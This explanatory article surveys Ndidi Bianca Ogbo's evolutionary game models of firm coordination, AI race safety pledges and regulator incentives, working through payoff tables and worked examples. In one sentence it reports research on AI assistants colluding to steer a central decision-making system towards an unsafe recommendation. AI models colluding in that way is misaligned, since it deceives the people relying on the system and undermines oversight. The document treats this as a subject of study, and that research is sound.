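# Ndidi Bianca Ogbo's evolutionary game models of commitments, trust and AI regulation

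## Ogbo's research and the methods behind it

Ndidi Bianca Ogbo is a computer scientist in Britain who studies how competing firms come to coordinate, and how rules and incentives affect the adoption of new technology. Her main tool is evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when players copy others who earn more. In the papers she leads, the players are companies choosing between technologies. In papers written with larger teams, they are the developers, users and regulators of artificial intelligence, and the media that report on it.

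Ogbo earned a BSc in Information Systems and Software Engineering from Oxford Brookes University in 2011 and an MSc in eBusiness there in 2014. She worked as a business analyst, a bill-of-materials analyst and a business intelligence consultant. According to Teesside University's profile *Bianca Ogbo*, she began teaching at Teesside part-time in 2021, during her doctorate, and joined the staff full-time in 2023, the year she received her PhD. She has since left and is now Course Leader for the BSc in Business Computing at Ravensbourne University London, according to its page *Dr Bianca Ogbo BSc, MSc, PhD, PgCLTHE, FHEA*. She also leads a publicly funded health research project on trust and safety in AI for mental health support.

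Her thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment* (2023), examines when firms in the same market gain from agreeing in advance which technology each will adopt. It covers pairs of firms, then larger groups, then networks in which each firm deals only with its neighbours. Her first-author papers address the same question, beginning with a conference paper, *Emergence of coordination with asymmetric benefits via prior commitment* (2019), and a journal article, *Evolution of coordination in pairwise and multi-player interactions via prior commitments* (2021). Further first-author publications followed in 2022 and 2024. The most recent, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025), adds an institution with a limited budget for rewards and punishments.

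In her work on AI regulation, by contrast, Ogbo is one of many authors on a paper about users' trust in regulators and on later papers about the media and about language models playing regulation games, so the conclusions belong to the teams, not to her alone. Some of her publications appear under "Bianca Ogbo" or "O. N. Bianca", so it is easy to undercount them. Searches turn up no interviews with her or opinion pieces by her, so readers know her views on AI policy only through research papers, nearly all of them joint work.

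### Han's research programme

The Anh Han, a professor at Teesside, supervised Ogbo's thesis and co-wrote her 2025 paper. His survey of his group's work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), covers commitment, trust, guilt and AI governance, along with more abstract mathematics.

Ogbo took up the work on commitment. A prior commitment is an agreement that players make before a game about how to play it, and anyone who breaks it owes compensation. Setting one up carries an arrangement cost. Han's group first studied commitments in cooperation dilemmas, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted to let the others bear the cost. Two kinds of player exploit those who propose agreements. Some accept an agreement and then cheat, but large enough compensation drives them out. Others avoid the arrangement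 cost by waiting for someone else to propose. They do badly among themselves because they defect on one another without an agreement, while proposers who meet cooperate. Han reports that these agreements produced more cooperation than costly punishment with no prior agreement, and cites Ogbo's 2021 paper as extending the idea to coordination.

Funding is part of the connection between Ogbo's research and AI safety. Teesside's record of *Emergence of coordination with asymmetric benefits via prior commitment* links the paper to a grant that Han held from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The grant, "Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race", ran from November 2018 to July 2021. The institute also supported two authors of the 2021 paper. A grant about AI races therefore helped pay for research on firms choosing between technologies,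 though the firms in Ogbo's model are not in a race and make no decisions about safety.

Research at Teesside has since expanded to other problems. Adeela Bashir, a doctoral researcher in the school where Ogbo taught, described her work to Smith (2026) in *Cybersecurity, evolutionary game theory, and AI safety*. Bashir's models treat cyberattack and defence as strategies that evolve against each other, and a 2026 article applies them to organisations with unequal access to AI defences. Her latest work looks at AI assistants that collude to push a central decision-making system towards an unsafe recommendation. Research on trust has also continued. Han's 2022 survey describes players who stop checking a partner every round once the partner has behaved well for long enough. They can do better than stricter players when checking greatly reduces a player's payoff. *Trust or Check?* (2026) applies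 this idea to a repeated game between AI users and developers, in which every check on a system's output reduces the user's payoff.

### The AI race model

The group's basic model of AI development comes from *To regulate or not* (2019, journal version 2020), by Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts. The same four wrote the 2021 follow-up on voluntary pledges. Ogbo did not co-write either paper.

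In the model, two developers race to be first to build a powerful AI system in some field. The race takes W rounds at normal speed. In each round a developer acts either SAFE, which costs c and keeps its speed at 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and raises its speed to s, where s is greater than 1. The two share a market benefit b in every round, with more going to the faster one. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize B, which they split if they finish together.

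A developer that cuts corners risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p_r for a developer that is always UNSAFE, and half that for one that is UNSAFE half the time. The original model also includes a simple form of regulation, in which an inspector may catch an UNSAFE developer in any round, leaving it with no earnings for that round.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use a reduced version of the model for short races. It has no inspector, and developers are either always safe or always unsafe. This version is small enough to work through by hand. The example here uses the paper's values, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100, with the risk of disaster set at 0.6.

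When both developers are safe, each gets 50 a round from its half of the prize and 2 from its half of the market benefit, and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51. A safe developer facing an unsafe one loses the prize and gets only a small share of the market benefit, minus the safety cost, which comes to 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6. The unsafe developer finishes in two-thirds of the time and wins the whole prize, worth 150 a round, plus 2.4 from the market, but it keeps these gains with a probability of only 0.4, so it expects 0.4 × (150 + 2.4) = 60.96. Two unsafe developers split the prize and the market benefit, so each expects 0.4 × (75 + 2) = 30.8.

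| Average payoff per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 60.96 | 30.8 |

An unsafe developer earns more than a safe one, whether its rival is safe or unsafe. But two safe developers earn 51 each, while two unsafe developers earn only 30.8 each.

### From a payoff table to long-run behaviour

Classical game theory is used to work out what a rational developer should do given this table. The evolutionary method instead models a population of players who see how others are doing and sometimes copy them. This race model and Ogbo's own papers both use the steps below.

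Suppose there are 100 players, half of them safe and half unsafe, and each plays against all the others. With the payoffs above, safe players average about 25.5 and unsafe players about 46.0. Now pick two players at random, A and B, with average payoffs f_A and f_B. Player A adopts B's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The selection intensity, β, sets how strongly differences in payoff affect who copies whom. At β = 0, the probability of copying is one half whatever the players earn. Han and colleagues and Ogbo and colleagues both use β = 0.1. At that value, a safe player in this example copies an unsafe one with probability 0.89, and an unsafe player copies a safe one with probability 0.11. At β = 0.01, the same difference in payoff would make the first probability only 0.55.

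Copying alone eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy, and nothing further can happen. The models therefore add mutation: now and then a player switches strategy at random. If mutations are rare, each newcomer either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears, and the population never holds more than two strategies at once. The probability that a single A-player takes over a population of Z − 1 B-players is

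ρ = 1/(1 + Σ exp(−β[D(1) + … + D(i)])), with the sum running over i from 1 to Z − 1,

where D(j) is the average payoff of A minus that of B when j players use A. In the example, with β = 0.1, one unsafe player among 99 safe ones takes over with a probability of about 0.65. Pure chance would give 0.01. For a safe player among 99 unsafe ones the probability is so close to zero that it would never happen in practice.

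Repeating the calculation for every pair of strategies gives the odds of moving from any uniform population to any other. These odds determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. In this example, the population is unsafe almost 100% of the time. Ogbo and colleagues do the same with eight strategies, and the "frequency" of a strategy in their papers refers to this share of time.

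Risk dominance gives a quicker way to compare two strategies. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if a single A-player is more likely to take over a population of B-players than a single B-player is to take over a population of A-players. In a large population, this holds when A's two payoffs in the table add up to more than B's. The safe row adds up to 51.6 and the unsafe row to 91.76, so unsafe development is risk-dominant.

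Risk dominance matters more when each strategy is the best reply to itself. That is the case when the risk of disaster is raised to 0.8, which lowers the unsafe payoffs to 30.48 against a safe rival and 15.4 against an unsafe one. The unsafe row then adds up to 45.88, less than the safe row's 51.6, so safety is risk-dominant. In a population of 100, unsafe players do better than safe ones only when at least 58 are unsafe, and over the long run the population is safe nearly all the time.

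Very large populations allow a simpler description, replicator dynamics, in which a strategy grows when it earns more than its population's average. If x is the share of unsafe players, and f_U and f_S are the average payoffs of unsafe and safe players, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_U − f_S).

At a risk of 0.6, the last bracket is always positive, and unsafe development spreads until it is universal. At 0.8, there is a tipping point at x = 0.58. A population that starts above it becomes wholly unsafe, and one that starts below it becomes wholly safe. The finite-population method includes mutations and random fluctuations, so it gives the same long-run answer wherever the population starts. The two methods can therefore appear to disagree about the same game.

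### When unsafe racing is a problem

In a short race the prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter, and two conditions decide the outcome. Two safe developers each expect B/2W a round from the prize, and two unsafe developers each expect (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for both when p_r > 1 − 1/s. By the test for risk dominance, safe behaviour also wins the copying process when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

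With s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, where developers earn more by being safe and safe behaviour spreads without help. The range below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where unsafe development spreads and also gives developers higher average payoffs. In the dilemma zone between them, developers would all be better off being safe, but copying leads them to unsafe behaviour, as in the example with a risk of 0.6. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone, and that rules in the innovation zone would lower social welfare.

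Social welfare here means the average payoff among developers, who make up the whole population. Han and colleagues also let a disaster hurt the other participants in the race, and found the same zones. But the payoff table leaves out the public. A one-in-three chance of disaster may be worth taking for a company that risks only its own earnings, but not for the people who use its product. The innovation zone is best read as the region where racing developers have no common interest in safety rules. The later model of trust that Ogbo co-wrote includes users as players who can refuse to adopt an AI system.

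In long races, where the prize is so far off that yearly business matters more, developers who always act safely do better than unsafe ones. So do conditional developers, who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. The paper's main example, with a disaster risk of 0.6, shows both results. Where the risk is low, though, Han and colleagues argue that policy should encourage risk-taking, because developers are taking more precautions than the danger warrants.

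The zones also depend on there being one big prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) questions this assumption, arguing that advanced AI may support several solutions side by side. It suggests that joint safety testing between laboratories and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits, could keep development from turning into an arms race. If the runner-up also earns well, speed brings less advantage, and the thresholds above no longer apply.

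*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the race model's predictions with the choices of AI systems. The evolutionary calculation predicts 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% unsafe play at low, medium and high risk. A Qwen language model never played unsafe at any risk level when the race was presented as a story about technology. Other stories with identical payoffs produced between 0% and about 33% unsafe play. The paper does not treat this as a refutation, because the theory describes a population after much copying, while the experiment records single prompted decisions. The mismatch is still a reason not to read the model's sharp thresholds as forecasts of what any particular player will do.

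### Voluntary safety commitments

A regulator who knew which zone a race was in could punish unsafe work in the dilemma zone and leave the innovation zone alone. Early in a technology's development, nobody knows which zone a race is in, because the risk and the speed advantage are uncertain. Punishing all unsafe work doesn't require this knowledge, but in the model it also suppresses risk-taking that is beneficial in the innovation zone.

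Han and colleagues propose letting each developer choose, before the race, whether to pledge to act safely. Pledging slightly lowers its payoff each round, and the pledge binds only if both developers sign. A developer that refuses is free to act unsafely without punishment, but one that signs and then acts unsafely faces a sanction from its rival or from an outside institution such as the European Union.

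The payoff table shows why this can work. In the main version of the model, developers willing to pledge act unsafely whenever the other side refuses, so a developer that openly refuses cannot exploit them, and both earn 30.8. Two willing developers earn 51 each, minus the cost of the pledge. The sanction targets developers that pledge falsely, who would otherwise earn 60.96 and leave an honest partner with 0.6. It reduces the speed of both the cheat and the developer that punishes it. In one scenario, the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. In a harsher scenario, both lose the same amount of speed.

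The authors report that pledges backed by sanctions gave socially beneficial outcomes across the short-race scenarios they considered. Compared with punishment alone, these pledges made development much safer in the dilemma zone and left developers in the innovation zone free to take risks. This result about incentives rests on the generous assumption that someone notices a broken pledge while the race is still on. If developers could hide their shortcuts until the finish, they would again be tempted by the 60.96. The favourable verdict on the innovation zone also uses the earlier paper's measure of welfare, which leaves out the public.

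Ogbo's 2021 paper identifies the innovation race as a problem for future work, so the connection between the two lines of research was recognized early. They involve different kinds of agreement, however. Developers who sign a safety pledge all promise the same conduct, whereas the firms in Ogbo's model have to promise different conduct because they earn less if they crowd into the same technology. Whichever firm takes the more profitable technology must compensate the other.

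## Commitments between competing firms

In Ogbo's technology adoption game, two firms serving the same market each invest in either a high-benefit or a low-benefit technology. Each firm keeps the full benefit of its technology if they choose different ones, but only a fraction α of it if they choose the same one, so a smaller α means fiercer competition. Both firms would gain from choosing different technologies, although each would rather have the high-benefit one.

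Ogbo and Han first studied commitments in a two-firm game of this kind in *Emergence of coordination with asymmetric benefits via prior commitment*. In the main example of *Evolution of coordination in pairwise and multi-player interactions via prior commitments*, the high technology has a benefit of 6, the low technology has a benefit of 2, and each costs 1 to adopt.

| Payoff to a firm that chooses | Rival chooses high | Rival chooses low |
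|---|---|---|
| High technology | 6α − 1 | 5 |
| Low technology | 1 | 2α − 1 |

At α = 0.5, two firms that both choose the high technology earn 2 each, or 4 together. If they choose different technologies, the high firm earns 5 and the low firm earns 1, or 6 together. But the low firm could have earned 2 by also choosing high, so it won't agree to choose low without payment. Whenever α is above one-third, the high technology is the better choice whatever the rival does, so without an agreement both firms will choose it.

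Two outcomes are equally good for the pair of firms, but the firms disagree about which to choose. An agreement therefore has to settle which firm gets the better technology and what the other receives in return. In a cooperation dilemma, by contrast, the terms are obvious because everyone should cooperate.

### How a deal works

Before the game, a firm can pay an arrangement cost, ε, to propose that it and its rival choose different technologies. Some proposers want the high technology and offer to compensate the rival. Others offer to take the low technology and ask for compensation. If the rival refuses, both kinds of proposer choose the high technology.

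The other six of the model's eight strategies never propose an agreement. Two accept any proposal and keep to it, two refuse every proposal, and two accept and then do the opposite of what they agreed. Within each pair, one strategy chooses high when there is no agreement and the other chooses low. A firm that breaks an agreement pays a penalty to its partner.

A deal is fair if both firms end up with the same payoff after the proposer pays the arrangement cost, ε. With ε = 1, a proposer that takes the high technology earns 5, pays the cost of 1 and gives its partner 1.5, leaving it with 2.5. Its partner earns 1 from the low technology and receives 1.5, also ending up with 2.5. If the proposer takes the low technology instead, its partner gives it 2.5, and both firms again end up with 2.5. This is more than the 2 each would earn at α = 0.5 if both chose the high technology.

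A firm gains nothing by faking a commitment in this model. Suppose a firm promises to take the low technology and then takes the high one. Its partner has also taken the high technology, as agreed, so the faker earns 2 before any penalty, less than the 2.5 it would have earned by keeping its promise. The proposer also loses, because it has paid to set up a deal that the faker broke. In this example, a penalty just above 0.25 is enough to make proposers risk-dominant over fakers. The paper's main simulations use a penalty of 6.

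Proposers can depart somewhat from fair terms. With α = 0.5 and ε = 1, a proposer that takes the high technology can offer up to 1.75. Above that, firms that accept deals but never propose them become risk-dominant. When Ogbo and her co-authors varied the terms, the average payoff was highest with strict proposers in highly competitive markets and with generous proposers in less competitive ones.

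### When a deal is worth making

A fair deal in the main example gives each firm 3 − ε/2, whatever the value of α. Two firms that both choose high get 6α − 1 each. The deal is therefore better when

α < (8 − ε)/12.

The threshold is 0.658 when ε is 0.1, 0.583 when it is 1 and 0.5 when it is 2. If the penalty for cheating is large enough, the same condition determines whether proposers are risk-dominant over all six other strategies. In simulations with 100 firms, proposers dominated when α was below roughly these values, and firms that never propose and choose high by default dominated when it was above them.

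At α = 0.7, two firms that both choose high earn 3.2 each. A fair deal pays 2.5 when the cost of arranging it, ε, is 1, and would pay only 3 if arranging it cost nothing. Most firms in the model stop proposing such deals, but these proposals persist when selection intensity, β, is very low. In the 2021 paper, the average payoff at α = 0.7 and β = 0.01 is lower with commitments than without them.

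The method probably overstates the gains from commitments in some markets. It assumes that mutations are rare, so firms without commitments almost always choose the same technology, but some versions of the game allow a lasting mixture. The paper's second example lowers the benefit of the high technology to 3. At α = 0.5, replicator dynamics would then settle with 80% of firms choosing high and an average payoff of 0.8, compared with 0.5 if every firm chose high. A fair deal with ε = 1 gives an average payoff of 1, which is a gain of 0.2 over the mixture, less than half the gain of 0.5 over the uniform population.

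### Larger groups and networks

The 2021 paper also includes a five-firm version of the game. The market can support up to μ high-technology firms without reducing their benefits. If k firms choose high and k is greater than μ, each keeps only αμ/k of the benefit, and a matching rule applies to the low technology. With μ = 2 and α = 0.5, five firms that all choose high earn 0.5 × (2/5) × 6 − 1 = 0.2 each. If two choose high, three choose low, and all five share the proceeds equally, each earns 2.6 before the cost of arranging the deal.

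The group gains 12 in total from such a deal, but proposers are risk-dominant over every other strategy only if the deal costs less than about 1.05 to arrange. The limit is this low because a lone proposer pays the whole cost while four other firms free-ride on the benefits. Firms that refuse to take part and insist on the high technology are much less of a threat, because a single refusal cancels the deal for everyone, including the firm that refused. Proposers remain risk-dominant over these firms until the cost reaches 12.

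Commitments spread most when the market needs a mix of technologies. If μ = 5, every firm can adopt the high technology without crowding the market, so there is nothing to coordinate and firms that propose commitments do badly. Commitments raised the average payoff for every smaller μ tested. This version leaves out firms that fake commitments because they had done badly in the two-firm game.

Ogbo, Theodor Cimpeanu, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han extended the research to networks in *Shake on it* (2022). Ogbo's thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment*, compares a square lattice, where all firms have the same number of neighbours, with a scale-free network, where a few firms have very many. Without commitments, coordination and welfare were slightly higher on the scale-free network. With commitments, welfare was similar on both networks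 when competition was fierce, and slightly lower on the scale-free network when competition was weak. As in the earlier models, commitments helped most in highly competitive markets where they were cheap to arrange. The shape of the network made little difference, so the simpler model in which any firm can meet any other may be an adequate guide. A 2024 book chapter summarises the work with and without networks.

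### Splitting an incentive budget

Cheating is unattractive in the 2021 model partly because an honest firm sticks to its agreed technology even when its partner breaks the deal. In the 2025 model by Ogbo and colleagues, an honest firm instead adapts to whatever its partner does, a third party arranges the commitment, and the two firms share the cost. A cheat can now take the high technology, leave its partner with the low one and refuse to pay compensation. With benefits of 6 and 2, α = 0.5 and ε = 1, the cheat earns 4.5 and its partner earns 0.5, whereas two honest firms would have earned 2.5 each.

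An institution tries to prevent this with a limited budget per firm. It spends part of this budget rewarding firms that join a commitment, whether or not they keep it. It uses the rest either to reward firms that comply or to punish those that don't. Each unit spent raises or lowers a firm's payoff by one unit.

Rewards produced more coordination than punishment when the whole budget went on compliance. With α = 0.5 and ε = 1, this held across the range of budgets, both in the main example and in a second game where the high technology's benefit is 3. Results were mixed when part of the budget went to firms for joining, although the abstract reports that rewards "consistently" produce more coordination.

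| Benefit of high technology | Reported lead for rewards | Reported lead for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.015 (budget 0.6, 10% spent on joining) | 0.075 (budget 0.9, 30% spent on joining) |
| 3 | 0.31 (budget 1.0, 10% spent on joining) | 0.11 (budget 0.9, 60% spent on joining) |

The leads are differences in the frequency of coordination, so 0.31 means 31 percentage points. Ogbo and colleagues write that punishment typically performs better in the first game. Rewards have the largest single lead and are ahead in more of the second game, but they don't consistently do better than punishment. "Punishment" is also a misleading name for some of these policies. Where punishment leads by 0.11, 60% of the budget goes to rewards for joining and only 40% to penalties.

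The abstract also says that the best outcomes come from dividing the budget appropriately between joining and compliance. With a budget of 1, this is true mainly of punishment in the second game, which works best when about 60% of the budget is spent on joining. In the first game, punishment has only a slight peak, at about 20%. Rewards in the first game work best when nothing is spent on joining. In the second, they stay close to their best result until more than 90% of the budget is spent on joining.

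Ogbo and colleagues describe the first game as the one with stronger underlying incentives to coordinate, yet coordination there stayed low however they divided a budget of 1. This is probably because a firm that cheats an honest partner gains 2 in the first game (4.5 against 2.5) but only 0.5 in the second (1.5 against 1). A reward or penalty of 1 therefore more than cancels the gain in the second game but only halves it in the first.

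The paper cites evidence from several countries that financial incentives help firms adopt new technology, but some of it doesn't directly support the model. Firms in Ogbo's game need to choose different technologies, whereas in a Pakistani example, a subsidy for mechanised cutting worked best when neighbouring firms adopted the technology together.

### More coordination can mean less welfare

In the 2025 paper, Ogbo and colleagues measure how often firms coordinate, but not whether this makes them better off. In the second game, rewards keep coordination high up to α = 0.7, which they present as a strength. But at α = 0.7, two firms that both choose high earn 1.1 each, while a fair deal pays 1 before any reward. The institution would be paying firms to accept a deal that leaves them worse off without the subsidy.

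*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024), which Ogbo did not co-author, examines this problem more generally. It studies a cooperation dilemma with no choice of technology. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Social welfare is the population's total payoff minus whatever an outside institution spends on incentives.

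In one set of simulations, players gave up some of their own payoff to reward or punish each other. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward but lower welfare. Making punishment more powerful without increasing what the punisher gave up tended to increase cooperation and reduce welfare.

In the other set, an institution pays for the incentives. Rewards and punishments of equal strength and cost produced the same amount of cooperation, but punishment gave positive welfare only when each unit spent took more than 2 units from a defector. At 3 units per unit spent, welfare was highest with a penalty of about 1.6, when about 80% of players cooperated. A larger penalty would have increased cooperation but reduced welfare. When rewards delivered only 0.7 units for each unit spent, welfare was highest at about 50% cooperation.

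Part of the advantage of rewards comes from how the model counts costs. Money spent on a reward goes to another player, so if each unit spent delivers one unit, total welfare doesn't change. Punishment costs the institution money and also takes something from the defector. Han and colleagues also consider a reward that delivers 3 units for each unit spent, and find that bigger rewards always raise welfare, as expected when every payment creates more value than it costs. This result carries over to real policy only if an institution can deliver incentives at that rate.

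The same accounting applies to the 2025 technology game. In its second version, at α = 0.5 and ε = 1, a fair deal raises each firm's payoff from 0.5 to 1 before rewards. If the institution then gives each firm a reward of 1 at a cost of exactly 1 per firm, the reward and its cost cancel out, leaving the gain of 0.5. If administration raises the cost above 1.5 per firm, society would have been better off leaving the firms to crowd into the same technology.

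Two later papers, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), study cooperation and choose incentives to optimise welfare itself. Han and colleagues suggest doing the same for coordination and voluntary AI safety commitments, and point out that a full account would include the cost of the third parties that enforce agreements.

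### What would have to change for AI safety pledges

These firms' payoffs don't account for safety, so renaming the technologies to model AI safety would give a perverse result. If the high technology stood for fast, unsafe development and the low one for careful work, a successful deal would have one developer cut corners and pay its rival to be careful. A model of safety pledges needs payoffs from something like the AI race model, which the 2021 paper on voluntary safety commitments uses.

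Some of the same questions would apply to AI developers, although the numbers would not. Developers might wait for others to pay for setting up a pledge, as firms do in the five-firm game. An institution might also have to divide its spending between persuading developers to sign and checking that they comply. Studying that choice would require a race model that includes the 2025 budget, the risk of disaster and the advantage of finishing first.

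Monitoring would also need a more realistic treatment. Customers and rivals can usually see which technology a firm sells, but a developer's safety work is much easier to hide. The 2025 model has no random errors in how the institution hands out incentives, but it includes one kind of firm that ignores agreements and still collects rewards for compliance, because it always takes the low technology and an honest partner adapts by taking the high one. An AI developer might similarly look safe because nobody has yet tested its system in the conditions where it fails. Missed violations also increase the penalty needed to deter cheating. In the first 2025 game, a penalty of 2 cancels the gain from cheating an honest partner if the institution catches every cheat, but the penalty has to be 4 if it catches only half of them.

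Finally, the adoption game, like the AI race model, includes only the firms' welfare, and would have to include that of people outside the industry. An agreement that reduces competition now counts as a benefit even if customers pay more. Competition authorities might well treat a deal in which rivals divide a market and compensate each other as illegal collusion.

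## Regulators' incentives and users' trust

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the developers of AI systems together with users and regulators, who are absent from the technology adoption game. Ogbo is one of the paper's eleven authors, who are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate their contributions. They produced it at a workshop on modelling AI governance, with funding from the Future of Life Institute.

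Regulators in this model look after their own interests. For example, a government may delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which want to make a profit. Alalawi and colleagues ask what would make such a regulator enforce safety rules when lax enforcement is cheaper.

### The three-player game

Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator, drawn at random from three separate populations. The user either trusts and adopts the AI system or does not use it. The developer complies with the safety rules or violates them, and the regulator enforces the rules or does not enforce them properly. Players copy only others in the same role. If the user adopts the system, the payoffs are as follows.

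| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Complies | Cuts corners | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Violates | Enforces | r·b_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Violates | Cuts corners | r·b_U | b_P | b_R |

Safe AI gives the user a benefit of b_U. Unsafe AI gives only a fraction r of that benefit, and r is negative if the system does harm. The developer earns b_P from the sale and pays c_P for safety work if it complies. If it breaks the rules, an enforcing regulator always catches it and fines it u. Enforcement costs the regulator c_R, plus v for each violator it punishes. The regulator receives its funding, b_R, only if the user adopts the system. If the user doesn't adopt it, nobody earns anything, but a compliant developer still pays c_P and an enforcing regulator still pays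 c_R.

Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. Subtracting one average payoff from the other shows what each player gains by doing its part:

- a user gains b_U[y + r(1 − y)] by trusting
- a developer gains uxz − c_P by complying
- a regulator gains −c_R − x(1 − y)v by enforcing.

The regulator's gain from enforcing the rules is negative whatever the other players do, because enforcement costs money, punishing violators costs more, and the funding is the same either way. Regulators therefore learn from one another to cut corners, and z falls to zero. Developers no longer face fines, so they stop complying. Raising the fine u can't prevent this, because u affects the developer's gain but not the regulator's.

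Every system on the market is then unsafe. Users all adopt if r is positive, since an unsafe system is still better than none, and all stay away if r is negative. Alalawi and colleagues find that these are the only stable outcomes of the basic model.

### Rewards for catching violators

One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward, b_fo, for each violator they catch. A regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

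−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

This gain can be positive when many developers violate the rules. Once everyone complies, there are no violators to catch, and the gain falls back to −c_R.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose safety work costs a developer 1 and the fine is 2. Enforcement costs a regulator 1, and punishing a violator costs another 0.5. The regulator receives a reward of 3 for a catch and funding of 3 from adoption. The table below shows how much a regulator gains by enforcing if all users are willing to trust. The last column shows the second remedy, discussed later, in which users trust only good regulators.

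| Developers complying | Basic model | Rewards | Conditional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 60% | −1.2 | 0 | 3 |
| All | −1 | −1 | 2 |

With rewards, regulators break even when 60% of developers comply. Developers break even when half of regulators enforce, because the expected fine then equals the cost of safety. A population that starts at this point stays there, but one that starts elsewhere does not move toward it. If compliance rises above 60%, enforcement becomes unprofitable and falls. Developers then start violating the rules, which makes catching them profitable again, and enforcement recovers. Alalawi and colleagues find the same cycle in their numerical solutions. In these equations, the size of the cycle depends on where the population starts, but compliance averages 60% over a full cycle.

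Doubling the fine to 4 would leave compliance at 60%. It would only halve the share of regulators needed to keep developers compliant, from 50% to 25%. To raise compliance, the government has to lower the cost of enforcement or increase the reward for catching violators. Raising the reward from 3 to 5.5 brings average compliance to 80%, but no finite reward brings it to 100%.

Users may benefit from trusting AI systems even if only some developers comply. If 60% comply, a user gains from trusting as long as 0.6 + 0.4r is positive, that is, r is above −1.5. Users in this example would accept some harm from unsafe systems because most systems are safe. When r is negative, though, the outcome also depends on the starting point. If too few users trust at first, fines and rewards are too rare to matter, and developers end up building unsafe systems that users don't adopt.

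The preprint's stability analysis mistakenly lists universal trust and compliance without enforcement as a stable outcome when unsafe AI is harmful and the fine exceeds the cost of safety, c_P. Without enforcement, a developer saves c_P by dropping its safety work, and the outcome is unstable under the paper's own formula.

### Users who trust only good regulators

The other remedy relies on users. Under conditional trust, a user adopts an AI system only if its regulator has a good reputation, so a regulator that cuts corners loses its funding. Its gain from enforcing is now

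−c_R + b_R·x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y).

When everyone trusts and complies, this comes to b_R − c_R. Alalawi and colleagues leave out the stability analysis for this version, but their equations imply that full trust, compliance and enforcement are stable together if the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the fine exceeds the developer's cost of safety. The example meets both conditions (3 > 1 and 2 > 1). Neither condition includes the reward for catching violators, so the government could abolish it once everyone complied.

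That outcome is harder to reach than to maintain. If no regulator enforces and no developer complies, the first regulator to enforce benefits in the example only if at least 18% of users are ready to trust it. These early users also take a risk, because an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer but doesn't take its product off the market. If r is −1, conditional users lose on average until half of developers comply, and some may stop using AI before then.

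### The simulations

The paper also reports simulations with 100 players in each population and a selection intensity of 0.1. Users, developers and regulators each receive a benefit of 4 from the adoption of safe AI, before costs. The fine is 1.5, and safety work and punishment cost 0.5 each. Enforcement costs either 0.5 or 5.

| Cost of enforcement | Users' trust | Unsafe AI still useful (r > 0) | Unsafe AI harmful (r < 0) |
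|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unconditional | Users adopt; development is unsafe when rewards are low and partly safe when they are higher | No adoption |
| 0.5 | Conditional | Full trust, compliance and enforcement | Full trust, compliance and enforcement |
| 5 | Unconditional | Users adopt mostly unsafe AI | No adoption |
| 5 | Conditional | Less adoption; some safe development if rewards are high | No adoption |

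When the cost of enforcement is low, conditional trust works even without rewards. Under the paper's low-cost settings, with r = −1 and no reward, the method described earlier puts the population in full trust, compliance and enforcement more than 99% of the time. Where all regulators are lax, a conditional user never adopts AI, and so does no worse than people who reject it altogether. If there is one conditional user among 99 people who reject AI, the conditional strategy has a 0.01 probability of spreading to all of them by chance. The first regulator to enforce after that gains 3.

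The failure at the high cost depends on the values chosen for the model. Enforcement costs 5 there and funding is only 4, so a regulator loses money by enforcing even when everyone trusts it. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that conditional trust works if regulation isn't too expensive. In their equations, this means it must cost less than the funding a lax regulator would lose. If funding were 6, full compliance could be sustained even at a cost of 5.

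For rewards without conditional trust, the simulations predict less adoption than the replicator equations. In the paper's numerical solutions of the equations, the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5, two-thirds of developers comply on average, and users gain from trusting down to r = −2. In the simulations, any negative r ends adoption. The results differ because the simulations assume that mutations are rare, so users face developers who are either all safe or all unsafe, and never the mixture that would make trust worthwhile. A real market probably has both kinds of developer at once, so the equations may be the better guide on this point.

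The journal version of the paper, *Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2025), appeared online in July 2025 and in a January 2026 issue of *Applied Mathematics and Computation*. Its abstract describes the aim as "safe AI and user trust" rather than creating trustworthy AI, as in the preprint. The two remedies and the condition that regulation must not cost too much are unchanged.

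### Paying regulators when nothing goes wrong

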